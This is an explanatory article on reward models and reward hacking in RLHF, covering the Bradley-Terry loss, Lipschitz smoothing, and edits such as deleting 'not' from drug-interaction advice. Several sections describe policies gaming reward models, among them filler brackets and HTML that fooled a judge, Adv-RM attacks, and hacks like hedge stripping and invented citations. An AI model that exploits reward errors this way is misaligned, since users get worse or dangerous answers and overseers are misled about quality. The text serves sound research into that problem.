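# Smooth reward models and edits that change meaning

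## Reward models, reward hacking and two kinds of edit

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. Developers of language models use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful and accurate answer, but people can usually pick the better of two answers. Developers train the reward model on many such choices so that it can score any text, then train a second model, the policy, to produce text that scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

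Learned reward scores contain errors, and a policy trained to score highly tends to exploit them. One proposed defence is to make the reward model smoother, so that small changes to the text change its score only a little. This is difficult with language because most small edits to an answer don't affect its quality, but deleting the word "not" from medical advice can reverse it.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

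Each item in the training data holds a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as better. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes several ways of collecting these comparisons. Some projects asked annotators to choose between two responses, while others asked them to rank or grade a larger group. Developers often reduced the rankings and grades to pairs of one chosen and one rejected response, which discards how much better the chosen one was. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the labels come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both. The labels record judgements rather than facts. An annotator may reward a wrong answer for its confidence, a weakness that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists along with time pressure and ambiguity.

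Developers usually build a reward model from an ordinary language model. They add a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number, the score. Anything in the response, including a "not", can affect the score only through that state.

To fit the scores to the labels, developers rely on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the form that reward models use. Write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, and divide through by $e^{r_i}$:

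$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Its input is the reward gap, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A gap of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 4 to 98%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if annotators prefer one response to another 99 times in 100, the right gap is $\ln 99$, or about 4.6.

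Training looks for the scores that make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. When they differ by 2, it is 0.13 if the chosen response has the higher score and 2.13 if the rejected one does. The gradient that widens the gap is proportional to $1-\sigma$, the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. Training therefore adjusts the model most for pairs it ranks wrongly, and very little for pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide gap.

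The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of worth. A score of 3.2 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

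The loss also cannot represent a tie, the first limitation listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Suppose two responses are equally good. If many annotators compare them and split evenly, the average loss is lowest when the gap between their rewards is zero, as it should be. But if the dataset has only one label for the pair, that label marks one response as better, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows in that response's favor. The reward model may then learn a difference that does not exist.

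The loss also has no term for how similar the two responses are. Two answers sampled from a language model normally differ in many words at once, and any feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones will lower the loss. Such features include correctness and also length, because longer answers tend to win. Whether a reward model learns to react strongly to one "not" depends in part on whether its training data includes pairs in which a single "not" decides which answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that very similar pairs can make labels noisy and expensive, which is a practical reason to include few of them. However, the reward model inherits whatever the underlying language model had already learned about negation.

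### Policies and reward hacking

The policy is the language model that developers train, or select answers from, using the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the policy moves too far from a frozen copy of the original. They measure that distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every output and grows as those probabilities differ more. Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

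Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score by exploiting errors of the reward model while true quality stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a stricter definition, under which optimising the imperfect score must lower expected performance on the true objective. It also describes how hacking usually develops. Early in training, higher scores go with better answers. Stronger optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score follows superficial correlates of quality. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list response length, markdown formatting, emojis and certain word sequences among the features that policies exploit. They add that the reward model's errors grow during training because the model stays fixed while the policy's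 output shifts.

Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert stresses that in over-optimisation, the broader term for the problem, the policy does get better at the task it was set. But that task was to obtain a high score, which was not quite what people wanted.

In one harmless but well-documented case, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to one reward signal, meant to encourage the playful style of an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to favour outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other outputs for the same problem. Training on this signal made the policy mention creatures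 more often, and the habit spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the signal from training.

OpenAI does not call this "reward hacking" or describe how the signal worked internally. The comparison was between whole outputs, which may have differed in other ways, so it does not isolate the effect of the word. Still, the case fits the definition well, because a turn of phrase that made answers no better earned a higher score and the policy learned to use it.

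### Two kinds of edit

Take the prompt "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and three possible answers.

- **Text A:** "It is not safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin."
- **Text B:** "It is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin."
- **Text C:** "Taking ibuprofen together with warfarin is dangerous."

Warfarin helps to prevent blood clots, and its main side effect is a higher risk of bleeding, according to *Warfarin*, a page of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Ibuprofen adds to that risk. According to *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions*, the risk of gastrointestinal bleeding is nearly twice as high when people take warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers, the class that includes ibuprofen, as when they take warfarin alone. The NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* advises avoiding the combination unless a doctor has approved it. Text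 A is blunter than this advice but is right as a general answer, and text B is dangerously wrong.

A and B form a minimal pair, two texts that differ by the smallest edit that changes the meaning. Deleting one word turns A into B. This is a meaning-changing edit, which alters what the response says and therefore its correct score. A and C are paraphrases. Turning one into the other is a meaning-preserving edit, which changes the wording or format but not the content or quality of the response. Turning A into C takes nine single-word insertions, deletions or replacements, so A is much closer to B than to C when measured by the amount of text changed.

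A good reward model would give A and C about the same score and B a much lower one. Sorting edits by what happens to the meaning and what happens to the score gives four cases:

| Meaning | Score | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | A and C score about the same | Correct |
| Kept | Moved | C scores far above or far below A | Error: oversensitivity |
| Changed | Kept | B scores about the same as A | Error: overstability |
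| Changed | Moved | B scores far below A | Correct |

The names of the two errors come from research on automatic essay marking. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) called a marking system oversensitive if a small change to an essay caused a large change in its score, and overstable if large changes to the essay barely changed its score. Their definitions depend on how much of the essay changes. For a reward model, it is better to consider how much the meaning changes, since a model that scores A and B alike is too stable even though the edit between them is tiny. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction between adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, they call the two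 kinds sensitivity-based and invariance-based. The table leaves out one further failure, in which the reward model responds to the "not" in the wrong direction and scores B well above A.

A policy can exploit oversensitivity. If A scores 3 and C scores 1, the policy can gain two points by changing its phrasing without telling the reader anything new. The goblins look like a case of this, at least to the extent that the creature words themselves raised the score.

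Overstability is easier to overlook, because the order of the scores may still be right. Suppose that A scores 3.0 and B scores 2.9. A test that checks only which scores higher would count that as a success. But if the policy attaches a longer and more confident explanation to B, and the reward model adds half a point for length, B scores 3.4 and best-of-n sampling selects B, the dangerous answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states that if a bad output has a higher score than the truly best one, maximising the score can lead to reward hacking. It also states that training can stall near a bad output whose score is above the policy's current average but below that of the best output, so B can do harm even if it never has the highest score.

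Smoothing directly targets oversensitivity by limiting how much the score can change for a given amount of change in the text. This limit is expressed as a Lipschitz constant. If the amount of change is the number of words changed, the limit is tightest for minimal pairs, which differ by very few words but can need very different scores. If nearly everyone agrees that A is better than B, their scores should differ by 4 or 5 on the log-odds scale above, even when the texts differ by only one deleted word.

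The two aims are logically compatible. A reward model whose scores depended only on what a response says and how well it says it would commit neither error. A model that gave every response the same score would never be oversensitive, but it would be overstable on every meaning-changing edit. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) call for the same selective robustness in language models that write code, which should overlook a typo in the instructions but react when "max" becomes "min". Developers cannot train a reward model on meaning directly. They have only labelled pairs, some measure of the distance between texts, and whatever edits they think to include. Can training on these reduce one error without increasing the other?

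## Lipschitz continuity and other meanings of "smooth"

The answer depends on what "smooth" means. Its most exact meaning is Lipschitz continuity, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. A reward model $r$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number $L$ such that, for every prompt $x$ and every two responses $y$ and $y'$,

$$|r(x,y) - r(x,y')| \le L \, d(y,y')$$

where $d$ is a distance between the responses. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ that works, or in other words the largest ratio of change in score to distance. The general definition, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give it, needs a distance for the inputs and another for the outputs. Scores are numbers, so their distance is just their difference. Texts have no such obvious distance, and $L$ has no value until someone chooses one.

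Suppose a reward model scores text A ("It is not safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin") at 3.0 and text B, the same sentence without "not", at −1.6, a gap of 4.6. If $d$ counts the words an editor must insert, delete or replace, A and B are 1 apart, so $L$ must be at least 4.6. If $d$ counts characters, they are 4 apart (three letters and a space), and this pair requires $L$ to be at least 1.15. If $d$ measured difference in meaning and put them 10 apart, the minimum would be 0.46. Only $d$ differs between these cases; the model and its scores stay the same.

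Most of the methods below limit $L$ with respect to yet another distance, the ordinary geometric distance between token embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a language model first turns a token into. This distance doesn't match the number of edits or the change in meaning. Replacing one token changes one embedding, but deleting "not" moves every later token forward one place, so the two versions differ all the way to the end of the sentence when compared position by position.

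### Global and local constants

A global constant covers every pair of inputs, while a local constant covers only the pairs in some region, such as all inputs within a certain distance of text A. For a function with a gradient, the constant over a region without holes or dents is the steepest slope in that region. The logistic function $\sigma$ from the Bradley-Terry model is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so its global constant is 1/4. In their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove this value and correct earlier work that gave it as 1. Close to an input of 4, the slope is only about 0.018, so the local constant there is fourteen times smaller.

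A good reward model might behave similarly, with scores that drop steeply where a "not" is removed from a medical warning and hardly change elsewhere. Its global Lipschitz constant would be large, although most of its local constants would be small. Limiting the global constant puts the same limit on how fast scores can change everywhere, including where they should drop steeply.

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. Researchers therefore use either upper bounds, which are never too low but can be far too high, or estimates from sampled gradients. Luo and colleagues note that these estimates are often close to the true local value but come with no guarantee.

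### Limiting the constant during training

The usual upper bound on $L$ is the product of the largest singular values of the network's weight matrices. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A matrix can stretch a vector by at most a factor equal to its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm, and ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. When one function feeds another, the Lipschitz constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants.

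A network with two positive inputs, $u_1$ and $u_2$, shows why the product bound can be too high. The first layer doubles $u_1$ and leaves $u_2$ alone, so its largest singular value is 2. The second layer multiplies the results by 3 and 4 and adds them, so its largest singular value is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The product bound is therefore 10, but the score is $6u_1+4u_2$, whose steepest slope is $\sqrt{6^2+4^2}$, or about 7.2. The two differ because the first layer stretches $u_1$ most, while the second gives more weight to $u_2$. In a deep network, this slack multiplies from layer to layer.

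Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value after every update, so that no layer stretches its input. In the example, the first layer's weights become 1 and 0.5, and the second layer's become 0.6 and 0.8. The bound falls to 1 and the score becomes $0.6u_1+0.4u_2$, a tenth of the old score. A milder version, which Luo and colleagues also describe, adds the squares of the largest singular values to the training loss, so that training balances them against accuracy.

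A gradient penalty acts directly on the slope of the network $f$. The best-known form adds the average of $(\lVert\nabla f\rVert_2-1)^2$ to the loss, which pulls the slope towards 1 at the points where training measures it but gives no guarantee elsewhere. This is a particular weakness with text, because the gradient describes tiny movements of the embeddings, and no other sentence is that close. The penalty can flatten the score right around A and B and still let it change sharply between them.

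Other designs make every layer 1-Lipschitz by construction. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate vectors without changing their length. Since ReLU loses information about negative numbers, designers often replace it with GroupSort, which sorts the numbers in small groups and loses nothing but their order. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, describe the guarantee that such a network gives when the sign of its output decides between two classes: if the output is 3, no change to the input smaller than 3 can flip the decision. A reward model with a cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable answers would get the same guarantee. It would hold for a typo and for a deleted "not" alike, if both were small under the chosen distance. (Guarantees that count edited words instead of distances between embeddings also exist.)

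### Why attention has no global bound

Modern reward models are transformers, and these methods are hard to apply to self-attention, the central operation in a transformer. Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the vectors in the text. The weights come from dot products, so they also depend on those vectors. Kim and colleagues proved that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

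An example with three tokens shows why. Suppose each token is a single number, with values $0$, $s$ and $-s$, and each token gives every token an attention weight proportional to $e^{\text{product}}$, where the product is of their two values. The token at 0 has a product of zero with every token, so it weights all three equally and its output is their average, 0. If its value increases slightly, the weights shift towards $s$ and away from $-s$, and the output rises at a rate of $(1+2s^2)/3$. That rate is 1 when $s=1$, 67 when $s=10$ and 6,667 when $s=100$. It depends on how spread out the other tokens are, and the definition of attention doesn't limit that spread.

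Real models have finite vocabularies and text lengths, so the set of possible inputs is also finite, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out. Any reward model therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant on that set, but the constant may be enormous, and the known bounds grow with the size of the vectors and the length of the text. Kim and colleagues proposed computing the attention weights from the distance between vectors instead of their dot product, which gives a bound that no longer depends on the size of the vectors but still grows with length. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, has the same problem as attention because it divides by the standard deviation of a vector's entries, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

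In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues removed layer normalisation, changed the scaling of attention and of the connections between layers, and capped the weights after every training step. They tested these changes on 145-million-parameter language models trained to predict the next token of internet text.

| Model | Upper bound on $L$ | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy |
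|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Constrained | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Constrained | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Constrained | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

A Lipschitz bound of 10 reduced accuracy by nearly half. Matching the baseline required four times as much text and a bound of $10^{264}$, which is too large to rule out anything that could happen in practice. The true constants are probably much lower. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the $10^{264}$ model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the model was far from the worst case the bound allows. The constrained models also trained stably without the usual safeguards, while the same design without weight caps diverged.

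Small models did better. A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text, with a lower loss than a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned. All of these models predict tokens rather than score answers, so the accuracy figures are only a rough guide to how much accuracy a reward model would lose. But they show that a meaningful global guarantee still came with a large loss of accuracy, even in models much smaller than current language models.

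### Three other properties that go by the same name

Researchers also use "smooth" or "flat" to describe a model's parameters. A trained model is in a flat region if small changes to its weights barely change its loss or its expected reward. Even in a flat region, a reward model's scores can change steeply from one text to another. For example, it could score A and B 4.6 points apart, and still do so after a small random change to all its weights.

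Connecting the two properties requires extra assumptions. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalise steepness in the policy's parameters and argue that this steers the policy away from responses around which the reward changes abruptly. Their proof assumes that responses vary continuously and that the true reward is itself Lipschitz. They acknowledge that the necessary distance is hard to define for language, and suggest using a language model's internal states because these might reflect meaning. If the distance were the number of edited words, the true reward could not have a small Lipschitz constant, because it changes abruptly between A and B.

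A third meaning concerns time. Some reward models score a response as it grows, after each token or each step of reasoning, and developers may want successive scores to be close together. Temporal-difference reward models are designed for this. Smoothness in this sense concerns the difference in score between an unfinished response and the same response one step later, not between two different responses. A and B both begin with "It is" and then differ, with seven more words in A and six in B. If each word can change the score by at most 0.5, the two final scores can still end up 6.5 apart, so a model can be smooth over time and still score A and B very differently because of a "not".

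Finally, "smooth" can mean that paraphrases get equal scores. A training penalty can enforce this by comparing the scores of A and C ("Taking ibuprofen together with warfarin is dangerous"), which is nine word edits from A but equally good. The penalty applies to paraphrases regardless of the number of edits, so it covers small edits only when they keep the meaning and does not apply to B.

A Lipschitz limit directly restricts how much a small edit can change the reward, whether or not the edit changes the meaning, provided that the distance measure treats the edit as small. Paraphrase consistency directly restricts only the effect of edits that preserve meaning. Flat parameters and small steps between tokens affect the gap between A and B only indirectly, if at all. Evidence that one of these properties reduces reward hacking is not evidence about the others.

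### Scale

A low Lipschitz constant does not necessarily make a reward model insensitive to the word "not". In the two-layer example, normalisation reduced the bound from 10 to 1, but only by dividing every score by ten. The ranking of responses stayed the same, so best-of-n sampling would have picked the same response.

Béthune and colleagues make this argument for classifiers in general. Dividing the outputs of any network with constant $L$ by $L$ gives a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same decisions. To show how little the limit restricts what a network can distinguish, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on images with random labels, which it could only memorise. The same reasoning applies to the transformers above. In exact arithmetic, dividing the outputs of the $10^{264}$ model by $10^{263}$ would lower its bound to 10 and leave its accuracy at 39.5%. The accuracy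 lost with a low bound is therefore partly due to keeping the outputs at a scale that suits the training loss.

The scale of a reward model's outputs matters because the Bradley-Terry loss treats the difference between two rewards as the log-odds that one response beats the other. Suppose responses A and B differ by one word, and the reward can change by at most 0.5 per edited word during training. The model can then give A at most a 62% chance of beating B, and its loss on that pair cannot fall below 0.47, however clearly annotators prefer A. Béthune and colleagues suggest multiplying the outputs by a constant (a "temperature") inside the loss. Multiplying by ten has the same effect on the fit as making the limit ten times looser. They agree that a Lipschitz limit reduces what a network can express when the exact output values matter, as in regression.

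What a change of scale does to the policy depends on the training algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts their mean score from each score and divides by their standard deviation. The result, the advantage, determines how strongly training makes each response more or less probable. *MO-GRPO* (2025) includes the short proof that scale drops out. If every score $r$ becomes $ar+b$, with $a$ positive, then the mean $\mu$ becomes $a\mu+b$, the standard deviation $s$ becomes $as$, and

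$$\frac{(ar+b)-(a\mu+b)}{as}=\frac{r-\mu}{s}$$

Dividing all scores by ten therefore changes nothing, except through the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Other algorithms, such as the variant Dr. GRPO, keep the scale because they leave out the division, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirms that a rescaling of the rewards is then preserved. In that case, smaller scores slow learning and strengthen the Kullback-Leibler penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training takes long when the scores of likely responses vary little, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Dividing scores by ten divides their variance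 by a hundred. As for the penalty, a reward of $r/10$ with a penalty weight of 0.01 has the same optimum as a reward of $r$ with a weight of 0.1.

This can mislead anyone who tests a smoother reward model. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with the older algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization, raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the policy's win rate, and that lowering the ceiling on the reward worked in much the same way. A smoothed reward model with smaller scores could produce a similar improvement without being any better at telling good answers from bad. A fair test has to put both models' scores on the same scale first, as Razin and colleagues did.

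With scale accounted for, the useful quantity is the gap from a meaning-changing edit divided by the gap from a paraphrase. The table compares three imaginary reward models on texts A, B and C. $L$ is the smallest value per edited word that fits these three texts.

| Reward model | Scores of A, B, C | $L$ | A–B gap ÷ A–C gap | GRPO advantages of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 3.0, −1.6, 2.5 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.82, −1.41, 0.58 |
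| Sharp, divided by 46 | 0.065, −0.035, 0.054 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 0.82, −1.41, 0.58 |
| Blunt | 3.0, 2.9, 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.93, 0.46, −1.39 |

The last two models have the same Lipschitz constant, but one trains the policy to avoid the dangerous answer, while the blunt one makes that answer more probable and suppresses a correct paraphrase. GRPO makes the blunt model's mistake worse because it enlarges whatever score differences remain. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the same effect for noise in the scores.

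*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* also reports an experiment with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 48.7% to 52.6%.

A Lipschitz limit favors the blunt model if distance is measured in words, though the limit alone does not determine which of the two models training will find. A limit of 0.1 per word allows a gap of up to 0.1 between A and B and up to 0.9 between A and C, because the paraphrase changes nine times as many words. Unless the loss is rescaled to make small gaps count, a model under such a limit can reduce its loss more easily through features spread over many words, such as length and tone, than through a single "not".

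## Why a smoother reward model should be harder to exploit

A limit on how fast scores can change may weaken the reward model's response to a "not", so developers need a good reason to want one. The usual argument for a limit has four steps.

1. Optimisation leads the policy to text that the reward model scores too highly.
2. Many of these errors are narrow peaks. One wording scores far too high, while slightly different wordings score about right.
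3. Smoothing lowers narrow peaks.
4. The policy therefore has less to gain from the reward model's errors.

Kim and Sim make this argument for image generators in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*. They compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, where a change too small to see can flip the predicted label. How well the argument applies to text depends mostly on whether the reward model's errors are narrow.

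### Optimisation seeks out overestimates

Optimizing a policy against a reward model favors responses that the model overestimates. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error. If a policy generates several equally good responses whose errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, best-of-n sampling picks the one with the largest error. That error averages about 1.8 for 16 responses and 3.2 for 1,000, even though the reward model is right on average. Reinforcement learning repeats a similar selection many times, each time making the high-scoring responses more probable.

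Rare errors matter more as the search samples more responses. If one response in 1,000 lands on a peak, a batch of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing such a response, and a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance.

Ackermann and colleagues trained small language models on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, using another small language model as the judge. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Unrestrained training reduced the share of test problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved from 37.5% to 1.9%. It filled the output with superfluous brackets and new HTML tags, which fooled the judge.

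### How narrow are the errors?

The most direct evidence for narrow peaks comes from images. Kim and Sim fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on scores from a reward model called HPSv2. During training they measured sharpness, which is how far a generated image's score fell after one small step in the direction that lowered it fastest. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with the images' scores from PickScore and −0.67 with those from ImageReward, two other reward models that stood in for human preference. These correlations were measured over the course of training, so anything else that grew during training would also correlate with falling quality.

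A policy can also reach narrow peaks in the reward more easily when it generates images. The training methods that Kim and Sim studied pass the reward model's gradient back through the image to the generator, so each update follows the direction in which the reward rises fastest locally. A language policy usually receives only the scores of the texts it sampled. Texts also can't differ by amounts too small to see, as images can.

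Ackermann and colleagues have indirect evidence for text. They trained a one-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They tracked the length of the policy's gradient, the largest drop in expected reward after 32 random nudges to the policy's weights, and the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's own summaries. Within each stage of training, all three fell together once the reward had levelled off. So the reward model was more accurate where expected reward was flatter, although this flatness was measured across nearby policy weights, not nearby texts.

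Their proof that links sharpness to error assumes a true reward with Lipschitz constant $L$. Let $P$ be the probability that two responses sampled from the policy lie within distance $\delta$ of each other and yet have scores more than $K$ apart, with $K > L\delta$. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss then exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P$$

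If a tenth of all pairs have a true gap of at most 0.5 but scores that differ by more than 3, the excess is at least 0.022. But if distance is counted in edited words, $L$ must be at least 4.6 to accommodate texts A and B, which differ by one "not". The result then doesn't apply to any gap smaller than 4.6 between texts one word apart.

The main objection to the narrow-peak claim is that some of the worst errors lie far from ordinary text. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to look for these errors. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models and rewards the policy most when the one under attack scores a response above the average normal response and the other scores it very low. Such strong disagreement suggests that the response is unlike anything in the training data.

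Human judges confirmed that the attack worked in 100% of sampled cases against Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% against Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the Llama model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to responses without punctuation. TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded in only 13% to 20% of cases.

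That contrast is weaker evidence against narrow peaks than it seems, because an attack counted as a success only if the response scored higher despite being worse. A synonym that raises the score by two points without changing the quality is the kind of narrow peak the argument is about, but it would count as a failed attack.

Ordinary training also reached such bad responses less often. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the usual number of steps, human judges counted 18% to 24% of its responses as successful attacks, and many of the others were good answers with quirks such as excessive formatting. Even so, the distant errors seem to matter in practice. Adding about 1,000 Adv-RM responses to the reward model's training data, as examples of bad answers, let later policies keep improving for two to three times as many steps. The procedure took three times the computation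 of standard RLHF.

Other errors occur in text that is very close to good text. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built RewardHackBench in *HARVE*, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a hacked one. For 784 of the pairs, on law, policy and compliance, a language model rewrote the good response to introduce one specific flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the rewrites. Liu and colleagues scored the pairs with eight open reward models. The table gives the share of pairs in which the hacked response scored at least as high as the good one, averaged over the eight models.

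| Hack | What the rewrite does | Hacked response wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge stripping | Removes words such as "likely" and "generally" | 40% |
| Missing elements | Leaves out one part of a legal test | 38% |
| Citation inflation | Adds real citations that don't support the point | 29% |
| Made-up sources | Cites invented cases | 23% |
| Legalese padding | Rephrases the answer in heavier legal language | 22% |
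| User-aligned reasoning | Bends the reasoning towards the user's wishes | 16% |
| Safety disclaimers | Replaces the answer with disclaimers | 13% |
| Burden inversion | Swaps which side has to prove its case | 3% |

Models differed widely, which the averages don't show. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the response without hedges higher in 79% of pairs, while another model of the same size did so in 24%.

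The hacked responses were on average 1% longer than the good ones. The edits could be larger than this difference, because a rewrite can change half the words and keep the length. In a published example about a tenant's rights, the hacked answer adds an invented case but also rewords several sentences. Edits that remove hedges are probably among the smallest. In a sample of 20 pairs with such edits, 17 differed in length by at most five tokens.

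At the other extreme, RewardHackBench includes 134 pairs from an older test in which the bad response is a fluent answer to a different but related prompt. The bad response won about a third of the time. Successful hacks therefore range from a few deleted words to an entirely different text.

### What smoothing does to near and distant errors

How much smoothing lowers an error depends on how far away the nearest correctly scored text is. Let $e(y)$ be the score of a response minus its true reward. If the reward model has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the true reward has constant $L^*$, then for any other response $y_0$ to the same prompt

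$$e(y) \le e(y_0) + (L+L^*)\,d(y,y_0)$$

Suppose a reward model's score can change by at most 0.5 points per edited word, and a set of paraphrases all deserve the same score, so that $L^*$ is 0 among them. A paraphrase two words away from a correctly scored one can then be scored at most 1 point too high. At a distance of 60 words, the limit is 30 points, which is too loose to rule anything out. A response that repeats the prompt may share few words with any good answer, so a local limit would do little to prevent the errors that Adv-RM found.

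Smoothing should help with near errors, but RewardHackBench shows why it is also risky there. Hedge stripping and burden inversion can both take very few words. Reward models often score an answer higher when its hedges are removed, and a tighter limit on the score change per edited word would shrink that unearned gain. Reward models reacted correctly to the swapped burden of proof in 97% of cases, perhaps because the rest of the answer then contradicts it. The limit would shrink that correct difference in score too, because edit distance doesn't measure which of the two edits deserves a large change.

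Liu and colleagues try a more selective flattening. They edit only $w$, the weights of the final linear layer that turns the model's internal state into a score. For each kind of hack, they take pairs in which the hacked response won and average the difference between the two internal states. They then subtract from $w$ the part that points in those directions. The score then reacts less to changes along those directions, or in reverse if the subtraction is strong enough, and reacts as before to all other changes.

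Without retraining, this raised the share of pairs ranked correctly by an average of 21 points for the kinds of hack it targeted. On the remaining kinds, three of the eight models got worse, by at most 1.9 points. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on the edited models, so we don't know whether a policy would exploit other errors instead.

Another approach limits the height of the scores instead of their slope. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces over-optimisation mainly to internal states whose lengths vary too much, since a longer state vector can produce a more extreme score. Its batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation pushes the scores in each training batch to add up to zero. Centring the scores does not by itself change the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on differences between scores. A very high score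 can still cancel a very low one, but Hong and colleagues report that the method reduces abnormally large scores in practice. Policies trained with the resulting reward models gave answers 40% shorter and had a win rate 7% higher on AlpacaEval 2.0. The method can lower a broad peak as well as a narrow one, and it does not directly limit the gap between the scores of A and B.

### Does the policy gain less from errors?

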